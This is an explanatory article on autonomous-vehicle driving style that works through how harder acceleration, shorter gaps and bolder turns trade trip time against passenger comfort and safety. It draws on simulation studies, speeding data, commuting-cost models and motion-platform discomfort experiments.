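# Driving Style, Passenger Comfort and Trip Delay in Learned Autonomous-Vehicle Control

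## What does it mean for an autonomous vehicle to drive aggressively?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software controls the steering, acceleration and braking. By early 2026 the American company Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten US cities, and the Chinese company Baidu was running a similar service in Wuhan and elsewhere, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The software often has several safe choices. It can pull away briskly or gently, and it can turn through a gap in the traffic or wait for the next one. Driving style is the pattern in how it chooses speed, acceleration, following distance and lane changes. A more aggressive style gives more weight to progress, with higher speed, harder acceleration, shorter gaps and more lane changes.

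An aggressive driving style may get passengers to their destination sooner, but it may also make them sick or afraid. In older driving software, an engineer could adjust this balance by changing a few numbers. Much recent research instead trains a neural network to drive, and the network's style results from that training.

### One trip in two styles

In *Capable and considerate*, Johansson, Ekman and colleagues (2021) compared a "Defensive" and an "Aggressive" driving style, which they had designed to be equally safe and to avoid extremes. Eighteen people rode once with each style, for about 15 minutes at a time, in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself. A hidden professional driver was at the controls and drove with equal skill in both styles. The researchers dropped one further participant who suspected this. The rides took place on a closed test course, part rural road and part mock town,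 with a red light, a roundabout, a pedestrian crossing and a cyclist to overtake.

The two styles differed most clearly in longitudinal acceleration, the rate at which speed changes along the road. In practice runs, the defensive style sped up at 0.6 to 0.9 metres per second squared (m/s²) and braked at 1.0 to 1.3 m/s², while the aggressive style sped up at 1.1 to 2.3 m/s² and braked at 1.7 to 3.1 m/s². At the top of these ranges, the defensive car takes about 15 seconds to reach 50 km/h from rest, and the aggressive car takes about 6. To stop from 50 km/h at a red light, the defensive car has to start braking about 75 metres away, while the aggressive car can wait until it is about 30 metres away.

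Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as abruptness. A car that builds up to 2 m/s² of braking over two seconds has a jerk of 1 m/s³. If it reaches the same braking in a quarter of a second, the jerk is 8 m/s³ and passengers' heads nod forward. Two rides with the same peak acceleration can therefore feel quite different.

In bends, the relevant quantity is lateral (sideways) acceleration, which passengers feel as a push towards the outside of the curve. It equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. On a street corner with a 15-metre radius, it is about 2.1 m/s² at 20 km/h and about 3.2 m/s² at 25 km/h, so driving 25% faster increases it by more than half.

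Following distance is easiest to compare as a time gap, which is the time the vehicle needs to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead at its current speed. At 50 km/h, a time gap of one second is 14 metres, or about three car lengths. Time to collision, also in seconds, is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and path. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A car that tailgates at the same speed as the car in front may have a time gap of only half a second, but its time to collision is undefined because the distance never shrinks.

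At junctions, driving style shows in the size of the gaps that the vehicle accepts in crossing or oncoming traffic. One measure of this margin is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If an oncoming car clears the patch one second before a left-turning car enters it, the post-encroachment time is one second.

Driving styles with higher cruising speeds often involve more lane changes too. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a manual page for a system that still requires an attentive driver, describes five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max. The faster profiles also change lanes more often. Style also affects how the vehicle carries out each lane change. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026) found shorter manoeuvres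 and stronger lateral acceleration in its aggressive style than in its conservative one. If the lateral acceleration follows one full sine wave, its peak is 2π times the lateral distance divided by the square of the duration. Moving over by 3.5 metres therefore takes a peak of about 0.3 m/s² in 8.1 seconds and about 1.7 m/s² in 3.6 seconds. Both durations are ordinary for human drivers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative for several of these quantities, with "assertive" as the step below aggressive.

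| Quantity | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap at steady speed | under 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 0.9–2.2 s | 2.2–3.0 s | over 3.0 s |
| Delay in moving off after the car ahead | under 0.3 s | 0.3–0.8 s | 0.8–2.0 s | 2.0–3.5 s | over 3.5 s |
| Post-encroachment time | under 1.0 s | 1.0–1.5 s | 1.5–2.0 s | 2.0–5.0 s | 5.0 s or more |
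| Braking needed to stop at a yellow light | over 3.9 m/s² | 3.0–3.9 m/s² | 2.2–3.0 m/s² | 1.0–2.2 m/s² | under 1.0 m/s² |

Most of these boundaries are based on human behaviour or on rules for human drivers. The average time gap on highways is about 1.4 seconds, German traffic law treats a gap of less than 0.9 seconds as endangerment, and driving manuals recommend 3 seconds. The braking boundaries are based on how drivers respond to a yellow light, where the median driver brakes at 3.0 m/s². By these braking boundaries, the hardest braking in the aggressive style of Johansson and colleagues would only just count as assertive, and all of their defensive braking would count as conservative. The same label can therefore describe rather different driving in different studies. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style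 Preferences* that researchers have no standard definition of driving style. It is safer to compare the numbers than the labels. The labels also do not show where discomfort begins, which requires separate evidence about passengers.

### Trip time, delay and lateness

Suppose, for illustration, that a trip takes 14 minutes in the defensive style and 13 in the aggressive one. Both times include waiting at lights and signs, as does the definition of travel time that TxDOT's *Traffic and Safety Analysis Procedures Manual* takes from the standard American handbook on road capacity.

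Delay is the extra time a trip takes compared with some reference trip. The *Term of the Road Dictionary* from PIARC, the World Road Association, uses a trip in free-flowing traffic as the reference. If that trip would take 9 minutes, the defensive ride has a delay of 5 minutes and the aggressive ride a delay of 4. Someone comparing two driving policies might instead use the faster one as the reference, which gives the defensive ride a delay of 1 minute. Readers therefore need to know the reference to interpret a reported delay or a percentage cut in delay.

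Lateness means arriving after the time the passenger wanted. A passenger due at 9:00 who sets off at 8:40 is on time with either driving style, so the minute saved by aggressive driving is worth little. If the same passenger sets off at 8:46:30, they arrive 30 seconds late with defensive driving and 30 seconds early with aggressive driving. Commuters tend to mind being late more than being early, and they mind being even slightly late. The value of a saved minute therefore depends on the appointment as well as the road, and a vehicle without information about the appointment cannot take that into account.

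### Comfort and the feeling of safety

"Discomfort" can mean poor motion comfort or low perceived safety, and either can occur without the other. Motion comfort is freedom from unpleasant bodily effects of the vehicle's movement, including motion sickness. Perceived safety is how safe the passenger feels, which may differ from the actual risk of a crash.

Haselberger and colleagues put 42 people in a driving simulator with a moving base, and ten had to stop because of motion sickness. Simulators can cause sickness of their own, so this proportion is weak evidence about real cars. They also report that oncoming traffic strongly affected how comfortable people found the ride, and they cite earlier work in which oncoming trucks lowered the sense of safety. An oncoming truck doesn't affect the passenger's inner ear, so the passenger would feel less safe even if the vehicle's speed, path, acceleration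 and jerk stayed the same.

If the two driving styles were equally safe, passengers' comments in the study by Johansson and colleagues show that a ride can feel less safe than it is. One passenger compared the defensive ride to being with a competent driver and the aggressive ride to being with "a less safe driver who took more risks". Another disliked the way the aggressive car cut corners "even if it is 100 percent safe". The second complaint seems to be a judgement of the driver's manners. It is not about nausea or fear, and softer acceleration would not resolve it.

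In the same interviews, passengers also distinguished style from skill. They treated strong acceleration or a short distance to other vehicles as part of a driving style, but tended to see a car that sat off-centre in its lane as driving wrongly. A car that wobbles in its lane is not driving aggressively, and changing its style setting is the wrong way to fix the problem.

### Where a learned policy gets its style

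The most direct way to give a vehicle a driving style is with a hand-written controller, in which an engineer programs rules and sets their parameters. A simple rule for following another car sets the target distance to 2 metres plus the speed times a chosen time gap. At 50 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives a target of about 23 metres, and a gap of 1.0 second gives about 16. Haselberger and colleagues observe that the driving functions now on the market mostly have predefined parameters of this kind. The effect of each parameter is easy to predict, but the engineer has to foresee the situations in which the rule will apply.

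A policy is the learned counterpart: a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into driving actions. It may contain millions of numbers, and none of them is the time gap. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, whose basic loop Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out. At each time step the policy receives a description of the situation, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby cars, and outputs an action, such as an amount of throttle and steering. A simulator works out what happens next. A reward function, which the developers write, then gives the result a score. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected total

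r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. Over many simulated trips, actions that lead to higher totals become more likely.

A learned policy's driving style comes from the terms in its reward function and the weight of each. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a comfort mode and a fast mode, and neither policy is given a rule for how hard to accelerate. At every step, the comfort mode's reward adds points for a good time to collision and a good time gap, adds 1.5 times the speed as a fraction of the limit, and subtracts the square of the jerk. Driving at the limit instead of at 80 per cent of it earns 0.3 extra points per step, while one step with a jerk of 1 m/s³ loses one point. Leaving the other terms aside, a burst of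 that size increases the total reward only if the car then holds the higher speed for at least four steps. The fast mode puts more weight on speed, so it takes less time to make up for the same burst.

A reward function can shape driving style only through the terms it includes. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that trained or tested policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and sorted the reward terms by purpose, mainly into safety, efficiency and comfort. Penalties for collisions and rewards for keeping a desired speed were among the most common, whereas their table lists only four studies with an explicit penalty on jerk. More studies penalised large or abrupt steering, which partly serves the same purpose. Still, the rewards for many of these policies did little to encourage smooth acceleration and braking.

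Imitation learning instead takes the style from human drivers. Developers record them and train the policy to do what they did in each situation. If the drivers followed other cars closely, the policy will too. When they differed, the policy can learn an average that matches none of them. For example, if half kept a gap of one second and half kept two, a policy trained to minimise its average squared error will learn to keep 1.5 seconds.

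Training a calm or an aggressive imitator therefore requires someone to label the recordings as calm or aggressive, and the labels depend on context. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for driving styles, labels recorded manoeuvres partly by rule. If there is a vehicle behind in the lane the car is moving into, the manoeuvre is labelled "aggressive" when the car accelerates strongly or changes heading sharply. For a move to the right with no vehicle behind, the rule also requires a high average speed.

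Both kinds of training set the driving style indirectly, and changing it later normally requires changing the reward or the data and retraining. Some learned systems avoid retraining by taking a style value as an input. In *STAGE* (2026), for example, larger values led to higher speeds and more overtaking.

### Safety as a limit on the trade

Safety, meaning the actual risk of a crash, is separate from trip time and comfort, and it limits how far one can be traded for the other. Following 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead, instead of 2, makes the trip somewhat less comfortable but faster. Following too closely to avoid a crash if that car brakes is a fault, however much time it saves.

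Gentle, comfortable driving is not necessarily safe. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 14 kinds of simulated traffic situation. Behind another car, it kept a time gap of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds and stopped more than 7 metres short, far into the ultra-conservative range. But when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, it did not steer aside in any of 153 runs, and 71 per cent of them ended in a collision. When a pedestrian stepped out away from a crossing, 79 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Over about 3,500 simulated laps among other traffic, the system crashed roughly once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. The researchers had given it the true positions of other road users, so poor sensing does not explain the crashes.

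The same system passed a test in which a car in the next lane drifted into its path. It hit nothing, but it let the gap shrink to an aggressive level in about half of the 108 runs.

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfort by Construction* that common simulators place no limit on the acceleration and jerk a vehicle actually produces. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in such a simulator can score well on safety with abrupt, last-second swerves and stops that passengers would not accept. A low collision count there is therefore weak evidence that the policy is suitable for carrying passengers.

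A hard stop does not always reduce the danger, since the car behind may hit the braking vehicle. Liu and colleagues therefore include the effect on following traffic when they assess a hard stop. For each situation, they also record separately whether the vehicle collided and, if it did not, how cautiously it drove.

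## How much time does a more aggressive style save?

In town, harder acceleration and braking save time mostly at stops. Suppose a car cruises at speed v, brakes at a steady rate b until it stands still, and later returns to v at a steady rate a. Braking takes v/b seconds. The car's average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers half the distance it would have covered at cruising speed, and it falls behind by half the braking time, or v/(2b). By the same reasoning it falls behind by v/(2a) while it speeds up again. One full stop therefore costs

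(v/2)(1/a + 1/b)

seconds, on top of any time the car spends standing still.

At a cruising speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with equal rates of acceleration and braking, a stop delays the car by 13.9 seconds at 1 m/s², 6.9 seconds at 2 m/s² and 4.6 seconds at 3 m/s². Going from 1 to 2 m/s² saves 7 seconds, while going from 2 to 3 m/s² saves only 2.3, although both increase the force on the passenger by the same amount. For the two styles that Johansson and colleagues designed, the delay per stop is about 13 seconds in the defensive style and 5 in the aggressive one at the top of each range, and about 18 and 10 seconds at the bottom. In both cases, the aggressive car saves roughly 8 seconds per stop.

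The formula holds only if the car reaches its full acceleration instantly, which would require unlimited jerk. If jerk is limited to j, each speed increase adds a/(2j) seconds to the time lost, and each braking adds b/(2j). With a limit of 1 m/s³, the three losses become 14.9, 8.9 and 7.6 seconds. Going from 2 to 3 m/s² then saves only 1.3 seconds per stop, because the car spends so much of the manoeuvre building up to the higher rate and easing off again.

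### A trip of eight kilometres

Now take an 8-kilometre trip with ten full stops, leaving out the waiting at each stop and the limit on jerk.

| Cruising speed | Acceleration and braking | 8 km at cruising speed | Lost at ten stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1 m/s² | 9 min 36 s | 2 min 19 s | 11 min 55 s |
| 50 km/h | 2 m/s² | 9 min 36 s | 1 min 9 s | 10 min 45 s |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² | 9 min 36 s | 46 s | 10 min 22 s |
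| 55 km/h | 2 m/s² | 8 min 44 s | 1 min 16 s | 10 min 0 s |

Doubling the acceleration from 1 to 2 m/s² saves 70 seconds. Where the limit allows it, cruising at 55 km/h instead of 50 saves another 45. The higher speed saves 52 seconds on the open stretches but loses 7 at the stops, because the car takes longer to slow down and get back up to speed. The saving from speed grows with the distance. The saving from acceleration grows with the number of stops, so the acceleration setting hardly affects the arrival time on a long motorway trip.

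Faster cornering saves little time. A right-angle turn with a radius of 15 metres is about 24 metres long. A car that takes it at 25 km/h instead of 20 saves 0.8 seconds in the turn. If it brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², it saves about as much again because it slows down less for the turn. Six such corners save about 10 seconds, but lateral acceleration in each rises from 2.1 to 3.2 m/s². For a passenger who dislikes being pushed sideways, this is a worse trade-off than the first step up in acceleration, which saves 70 seconds.

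### Following, overtaking and turning across traffic

A shorter time gap saves almost no time by itself. In a line of traffic, a car travels at the speed of the car ahead and arrives about one time gap after it. Halving a 2-second gap therefore brings the arrival forward by 1 second, regardless of the trip's length. The UK Department for Transport's *Research on the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes Californian research on experienced users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen gap to the car ahead. These drivers used a gap of 1.1 seconds on half of their trips, and some preferred 1.6 or 2.2 seconds. Choosing 2.2 seconds instead of 1.1 delays the arrival by about a second.

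A long gap can cause more delay if other drivers move into it. Each car that cuts in delays the autonomous vehicle by the gap that the newcomer keeps, plus a fraction of a second for the newcomer's length. At 50 km/h, with the average highway gap of 1.4 seconds, that is about 1.8 seconds per car. Ten cars that cut in and stay would add 18 seconds, but any that leave the lane again no longer add to the delay.

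Overtaking one car in a long queue gains one place, which saves about two seconds. Overtaking saves much more when a single slow vehicle is the only traffic ahead. A car stuck for 3 kilometres behind a lorry at 80 km/h loses 27 seconds compared with driving at 100 km/h.

At junctions without lights, the saving from a bolder style depends heavily on the traffic. If cars on the main road arrive at random at a rate of q per second, and the waiting car needs a gap of at least t seconds, its average wait is

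(e^(qt) − 1 − qt)/q

seconds. With 600 cars an hour, a car that accepts gaps of 5 seconds waits 2.8 seconds on average, and a car that insists on 7 seconds waits 6.3. With 1,200 cars an hour, the waits are 7.9 and 20.9 seconds. The bolder car now saves 13 seconds at a single junction, more than it would gain from harder acceleration at one stop. Real traffic often arrives in bunches, which leaves longer gaps between them, so the formula probably overstates the difference near traffic lights.

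### What traffic lights do to the saving

All these figures are for a car that can use the time it gains, but a traffic light may cancel the gain or multiply it. For example, suppose a light alternates between 45 seconds of red and 45 seconds of green, with no queue, and a car driven aggressively would reach it 8 seconds sooner than one driven defensively. If both would arrive during the same red phase, the aggressive car waits 8 seconds longer and gains nothing. If both would arrive during the same green phase, it keeps its 8 seconds. If it catches the end of a green phase that the defensive car would miss, it gains between 45 and 53 seconds.

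When the car arrives at a random point in the light's cycle, it gains nothing in about 41% of cases, gains exactly 8 seconds in another 41%, and catches an extra green in 9%. In the remaining 9%, it keeps part of the 8 seconds. The average gain is still 8 seconds, but on any single trip a passenger will most likely save little or no time, and will occasionally save a lot.

On many main roads, engineers coordinate the traffic lights so that cars travelling at a certain speed meet one green after another. If two lights are 500 metres apart and timed for 50 km/h, the second turns green 36 seconds after the first. A car travelling at 60 km/h gets there in 30 seconds and has to wait or slow down, so driving faster than the coordinated speed saves little time. A car that travels too slowly may miss the green and have to wait through a whole red phase.

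A car in a queue also can't pull away faster than the car in front of it, so only the first car at the line can save the full 8 seconds per stop. The savings for cars further back depend on the acceleration of every car ahead. Askari, Farias and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput*, simulated a long queue at a traffic light and counted the cars that crossed in the first minute after it turned green. With a maximum acceleration of 0.8 m/s², 20 cars crossed, compared with 23 at 1.5 m/s² and 24 at 2.5 m/s², so the gains shrink here too. With a red light 300 metres further on, the counts fell to 19, 21 and 22 because the queue at the second light slowed the cars still leaving the first.

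If the green phase lasts exactly one minute, the passengers in the 22nd car get through the first light at an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² but wait another cycle at 0.8 m/s². If the second light is red, they get through the first only at 2.5 m/s², and then join the queue at the second.

Askari and colleagues also simulated a 6.4-kilometre road in California with 13 sets of traffic lights. Some cars had adaptive cruise control with a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.05 seconds for ordinary cars, so they followed more closely. When a quarter of the cars had cruise control, those cars averaged 605 seconds on one route along the road, and ordinary cars averaged 640. When half had it, both groups averaged 583 seconds. When three quarters had it, the averages were 558 and 595 seconds. The closer-following cars therefore saved between 0 and 37 seconds on a trip of about ten minutes. The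 larger savings exceed the one second per gap calculated above, perhaps because some of these cars caught a green light they would otherwise have missed. But the standard deviation of trip times within each group was between 45 and 96 seconds, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Bruijl's student thesis at the University of Twente simulated self-driving cars of varying aggressiveness. The time gap also had the largest effect on the time lost at junctions there, and the setting for acceleration from rest had a smaller one. But Bruijl did not vary the acceleration settings as fully, and some of those left at their defaults had clear effects that Bruijl could not explain. A time gap setting that barely affects one car can greatly affect the twentieth in a queue, because the gaps between all the cars add up.

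### Cars that accelerate like trains

Le Vine, Zolfaghari and Polak examined the opposite choice in *Autonomous cars* (2015), a style so gentle that passengers could read or work as they do on a train. Le Vine told HERE (2015), a mapping company, that they chose rail for comparison because its accelerations are well defined and researchers know a lot about how people use their time on trains. They also argue in the paper that car passengers seem to feel discomfort at lower accelerations than drivers do.

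The researchers simulated a four-way urban junction with traffic lights, where a quarter of the cars were driverless and people drove the rest. The transport blog Greater Auckland (2015) reproduces an account of the design from the news site CityLab. In some scenarios the driverless cars sped up and slowed down like light rail, and in others like high-speed trains, which are smoother still. Some variants added longer yellow lights or longer following distances. The researchers compared 16 scenarios with a baseline of human drivers only, and ran each 100 times for a simulated hour. Congestion was worse than the baseline in all 16. The junction lost more capacity, meaning the number of cars it can handle, under the high-speed rail limits than under the light rail limits, according to the conclusion quoted in Viewpoint Vancouver's *Another Unexpected Consequence of Driverless Cars* (2015).

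All 16 scenarios were worse, which is good evidence that comfort adds delay at a busy junction with mixed traffic, but weaker evidence of how much. Trains carry people who stand or walk about, so rail limits may be stricter than a seated, belted passenger needs. The simulation also left out pedestrians, and some scenarios lengthened the following distance as well as changing acceleration.

*Automated cars* (Le Vine, Liu and colleagues, 2016), a later paper with the same first author, gives a more favourable result. It modelled a queue of automated cars leaving a light, each keeping enough distance to stop within the clear road ahead. In the baseline case, ten such cars cleared the junction in 25% less time than the standard American model predicts for human drivers. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a minority of very gentle automated cars among human drivers rather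 than a queue of automated cars only. Together, the results suggest that automation need not reduce a junction's capacity, but probably will if the automated cars are few and accelerate as gently as trains.

Acceleration still brings diminishing returns at junctions without traffic lights. *Capacity Analysis of Intersections* (2022) simulated a junction where connected automated cars cross cooperatively, without signals or fixed lanes. Doubling the maximum acceleration from 2 to 4 m/s² raised the junction's capacity by 17 to 28%. Beyond a certain point, the cars could not cross any faster because the junction's layout and their entry speed set the limit.

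### How much time speeding saves on real roads

Measurements of real driving mainly cover one part of an aggressive style, speeding. In *Speeding in urban environments*, Ellison and Greaves (2015) used recordings of 106 drivers over five weeks of ordinary driving. The average driver saved 26 seconds a day by speeding, or about two minutes a week. Ellison and Greaves judged that this saving was not worth the deaths and injuries that speeding causes.

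A much larger American study found a time saving of a similar order of magnitude. Nature Asia's *Avoiding speeding could have saved US drivers $22 million daily in 2021* (2026) reports that Bharat Jayaprakash and William Northrop analysed more than 120 million trips from four days in 2021, one in each season. The data came from vehicle manufacturers and gave each car's position and speed every three seconds, according to Scientific American's *Speeding may be costing drivers far more than a ticket*. When the researchers modelled the same trips without speeding, travel time rose by about 54 seconds per person per day, over an average daily distance that Fortune (2026) gives as 46 kilometres. At an average of 60 km/h, that distance takes 46 minutes, so speeding would save about 2% of the driving time.

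In the American data, drivers saved 54 seconds over 46 kilometres, whereas the higher cruising speed in the table saved 45 seconds over only 8. Real drivers save less per kilometre mainly because they speed for only a small part of the way. The American drivers sped on 43% of trips, and on those trips they were above the limit about 12% of the time. On a half-hour trip that is three and a half minutes, and driving 10% over the limit for that long saves 21 seconds.

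Both averages include people who never speed, so a habitual speeder saves more. Jayaprakash and Northrop covered only roads with limits of 45 miles per hour and above, and did not model how traffic would change if everyone slowed down. Even so, two studies with very different methods both found a saving of less than a minute a day. Driverless taxis may give up this saving entirely. Campolettano et al. (2025) used Waymo's cars as their example of a fleet that complies with the speed limit.

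### Why passengers expect to save more

People who choose a faster style on the motorway are likely to overestimate how much time it will save. Svenson (2008), in *Decisions among time saving options*, describes a time-saving bias, in which people judge time savings roughly by the proportional increase in speed. They therefore overestimate the saving when they are already driving fast and underestimate it when they are driving slowly.

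The example speeds in Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed* show the error. Going from 30 to 45 km/h is a 50% increase and going from 90 to 130 km/h is a 44% increase, so the two look about equally useful. Over 8 kilometres, the first saves 5 minutes 20 seconds and the second saves 1 minute 38 seconds. Travel time over a given distance is inversely proportional to speed, so the same percentage increase saves far less time when the trip already takes little time.

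New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, found the same pattern among the drivers it surveyed. The bias also affects the speeds people choose. In *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, Peer gave drivers hypothetical trips on which they had to speed up to arrive on time. Those who underestimated the time saved by speeding up from a low speed overestimated how fast they had to drive, and chose needlessly high speeds. The bias also appears when people drive in a simulator, so it isn't just a difficulty with arithmetic on paper.

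A passenger who chooses a fast setting in an autonomous vehicle may expect to save five minutes and save only one, so the choice is poor evidence that the time is worth the discomfort to them. A vehicle that can predict its arrival time in each style could show both times before the passenger chooses. This would remove most of the guesswork, though traffic lights would still make the difference uncertain.

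### What a saved minute is worth

Economists who study commuting usually work out the value of a saved minute from a model that William Vickrey introduced in the 1960s and Kenneth Small extended in 1982. It gives every trip a cost:

cost = α × (travel time) + β × (minutes early) + γ × (minutes late) + θ if late

Here α is the cost of a minute of travel, β the cost of a minute of earliness, and γ the cost of a minute of lateness. Small added θ, a fixed penalty for being late at all. Noland and Small note that the preferred arrival time in such studies is usually the official start of work. Vickrey assumed that a minute of lateness costs more than a minute of earliness, and *The Importance of Being Early* recounts how many researchers have since tested that assumption.

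The passenger in the earlier example is due at 9:00, and the trip takes 14 minutes in the defensive style and 13 in the aggressive one. For illustration, each minute of travel adds 1 penalty point, each minute early adds 0.5, each minute late adds 2, and being late at all adds a further 5.

| Departure | Defensive: arrival and cost | Aggressive: arrival and cost | Saved by the aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
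| 8:40 | 8:54, 17 points | 8:53, 16.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 8:46:30 | 9:00:30, 20 points | 8:59:30, 13.25 points | 6.75 points |
| 8:50 | 9:04, 27 points | 9:03, 24 points | 3 points |

When the passenger has plenty of slack, driving aggressively just replaces a minute in the car with a minute of waiting at the destination, so each minute saved is worth only α − β. When the passenger will be late anyway, each minute saved is worth α + γ, which is six times as much with these numbers. A minute saved is worth the most when it turns a late arrival into an on-time one, because it also avoids the fixed penalty. A reward that subtracts the same amount for every second of travel includes only the α term.

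Because trip times vary, the saved minute mostly changes the chance of being late. Suppose trip times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 102 seconds, the figure Askari and colleagues found in their simulation before any cars had adaptive cruise control. A passenger who expects to arrive two minutes early then has a 12% chance of being late, and saving one minute cuts it to 4%. For a passenger who expects to arrive ten minutes early, the chance is practically zero with either style. Leaving a minute earlier would reduce the risk as much as driving aggressively, without harder braking.

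## Which motions make passengers uncomfortable?

A car that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² saves about 7 seconds per stop but doubles the force on its passengers. They sense this force partly through the otolith organs of the inner ear, where tiny crystals lag behind when the head speeds up and bend the hair cells beneath them. The crystals shift in the same way when the head tilts, so a steady forward acceleration of 2 m/s² can feel like leaning back by about 11 degrees to someone with closed eyes. Steady speed doesn't shift the crystals, so a smooth ride at 110 km/h need not feel worse than one at 50 km/h.

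Passengers also feel the seat press on their skin, and their muscles work to hold the body in place. An adult head weighs about 5 kilograms, so at 2 m/s² the neck must supply a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The muscles can tense in time if this force builds up slowly, but if it builds up within a tenth of a second, the head moves before they can react, so jerk can matter separately from acceleration.

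The direction of the force matters because a car seat supports the body unevenly. When the car speeds up, the seat back and headrest push the passenger forward. When it brakes, the seat belt and the passenger's legs hold the body back, and in a bend most seats give little support at the sides.

A standing passenger has much less margin than a seated one. If the passenger's centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind the toes, braking harder than about 1.2 m/s² will topple them forward unless they take a step or hold a rail. Braking at that threshold would not throw a seated passenger from the seat. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports Swedish rail research in which walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, standing passengers somewhat more and seated passengers the most.

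### How people rated short pulses of acceleration

De Winkel and colleagues seated 23 university staff and students, aged 29 on average, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. Participants kept their eyes closed as the platform moved forwards, backwards, left or right in 136 short pulses. In each pulse, it sped up and then slowed down, with a peak acceleration of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and a peak jerk of 1 to 15 m/s³. After each pulse, participants rated their discomfort relative to a reference pulse, which was set at 100. At the end, they matched their numbers to seven labels, from "Excellent" to "Terrible", so that the researchers could put everyone's ratings on one scale from 1 to 7.

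Discomfort rose almost in a straight line with peak acceleration. For smooth forward pulses, the fitted relation was

discomfort = constant + 2.30 × peak acceleration − 0.05 × peak jerk

Each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration raised the discomfort rating by 2.54 labels for backward pulses and 2.99 labels for sideways pulses. Acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants.

A second model predicted the labels directly, and the researchers used it to work out the highest peak acceleration that still earns each label.

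| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 0.18 m/s² | 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 0.79 m/s² | 0.64 m/s² |
| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 1.79 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

Anything above the values in the last row counts as "Terrible". The researchers suggest "So-so" as the limit of what passengers find acceptable, which allows accelerations of up to 1.23 m/s² forwards and 0.98 m/s² sideways. At each of these limits, the model predicts that about 62% of ratings would be "So-so" or better, so nearly four in ten would be worse.

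Keeping to these limits makes trips longer. A car braking at 1.23 m/s² takes 11.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, 4.4 seconds longer than at 2 m/s². A car that keeps its lateral acceleration below 0.98 m/s² has to take a street corner with a 15-metre radius at 14 km/h. This takes about 3 seconds longer than cornering at 20 km/h, including the extra time spent slowing down.

Ordinary driving often exceeds these limits. When the same researchers recorded urban driving in The Hague, the top 1% of accelerations were above 2.2 m/s², which would rate as "Terrible" on their scale. The median driver who stops for a yellow light brakes harder, at 3.0 m/s². People put up with such driving every day, so the scale is probably too strict for a passenger who can look out of the window. Participants said afterwards that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself, and a passenger who sees a red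 light ahead expects the car to brake.

The experiment also can't separate braking from speeding up, because the platform sped up and then slowed down in every pulse, whether it moved forward or backward. The small difference between the two columns is therefore weak evidence about how much worse braking feels.

### Why higher jerk did not feel worse

The minus sign in front of jerk is surprising, but higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 participants and with more for only 6. This is probably because, at the same peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk is shorter. A smooth pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 1.7 seconds at a jerk of 4 m/s³, but less than half a second at 15 m/s³. Some participants found the shortest pulses too brief to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick.

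A car cannot shorten its manoeuvres in this way. To stop from 50 km/h at 2 m/s², it must brake for about 7 seconds, and jerk determines only how abruptly the braking begins and ends. The platform in the experiment could reach only 3 km/h, so it could not reproduce sustained braking. De Winkel and colleagues accept that higher jerk may still add to discomfort, and they did not test the near-instant onset of abrupt braking.

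By contrast, an older experiment on real manoeuvres, reported in *Control Method of Autonomous Vehicle Considering Compatibility of Riding Comfort*, found that comfort during a lane change depended more on jerk than on acceleration. In a lane change, the car has to cover a fixed sideways distance, so a quicker manoeuvre raises both. Making the 3.5-metre lane change worked out earlier in 3.6 seconds instead of 8.1 raises the peak jerk from about 0.3 m/s³ to 3.0 m/s³, which is 11 times the jerk before rounding, and produces 5 times the acceleration. The two findings are compatible, since higher jerk made the simulator's pulses shorter but comes with higher acceleration in a lane change.

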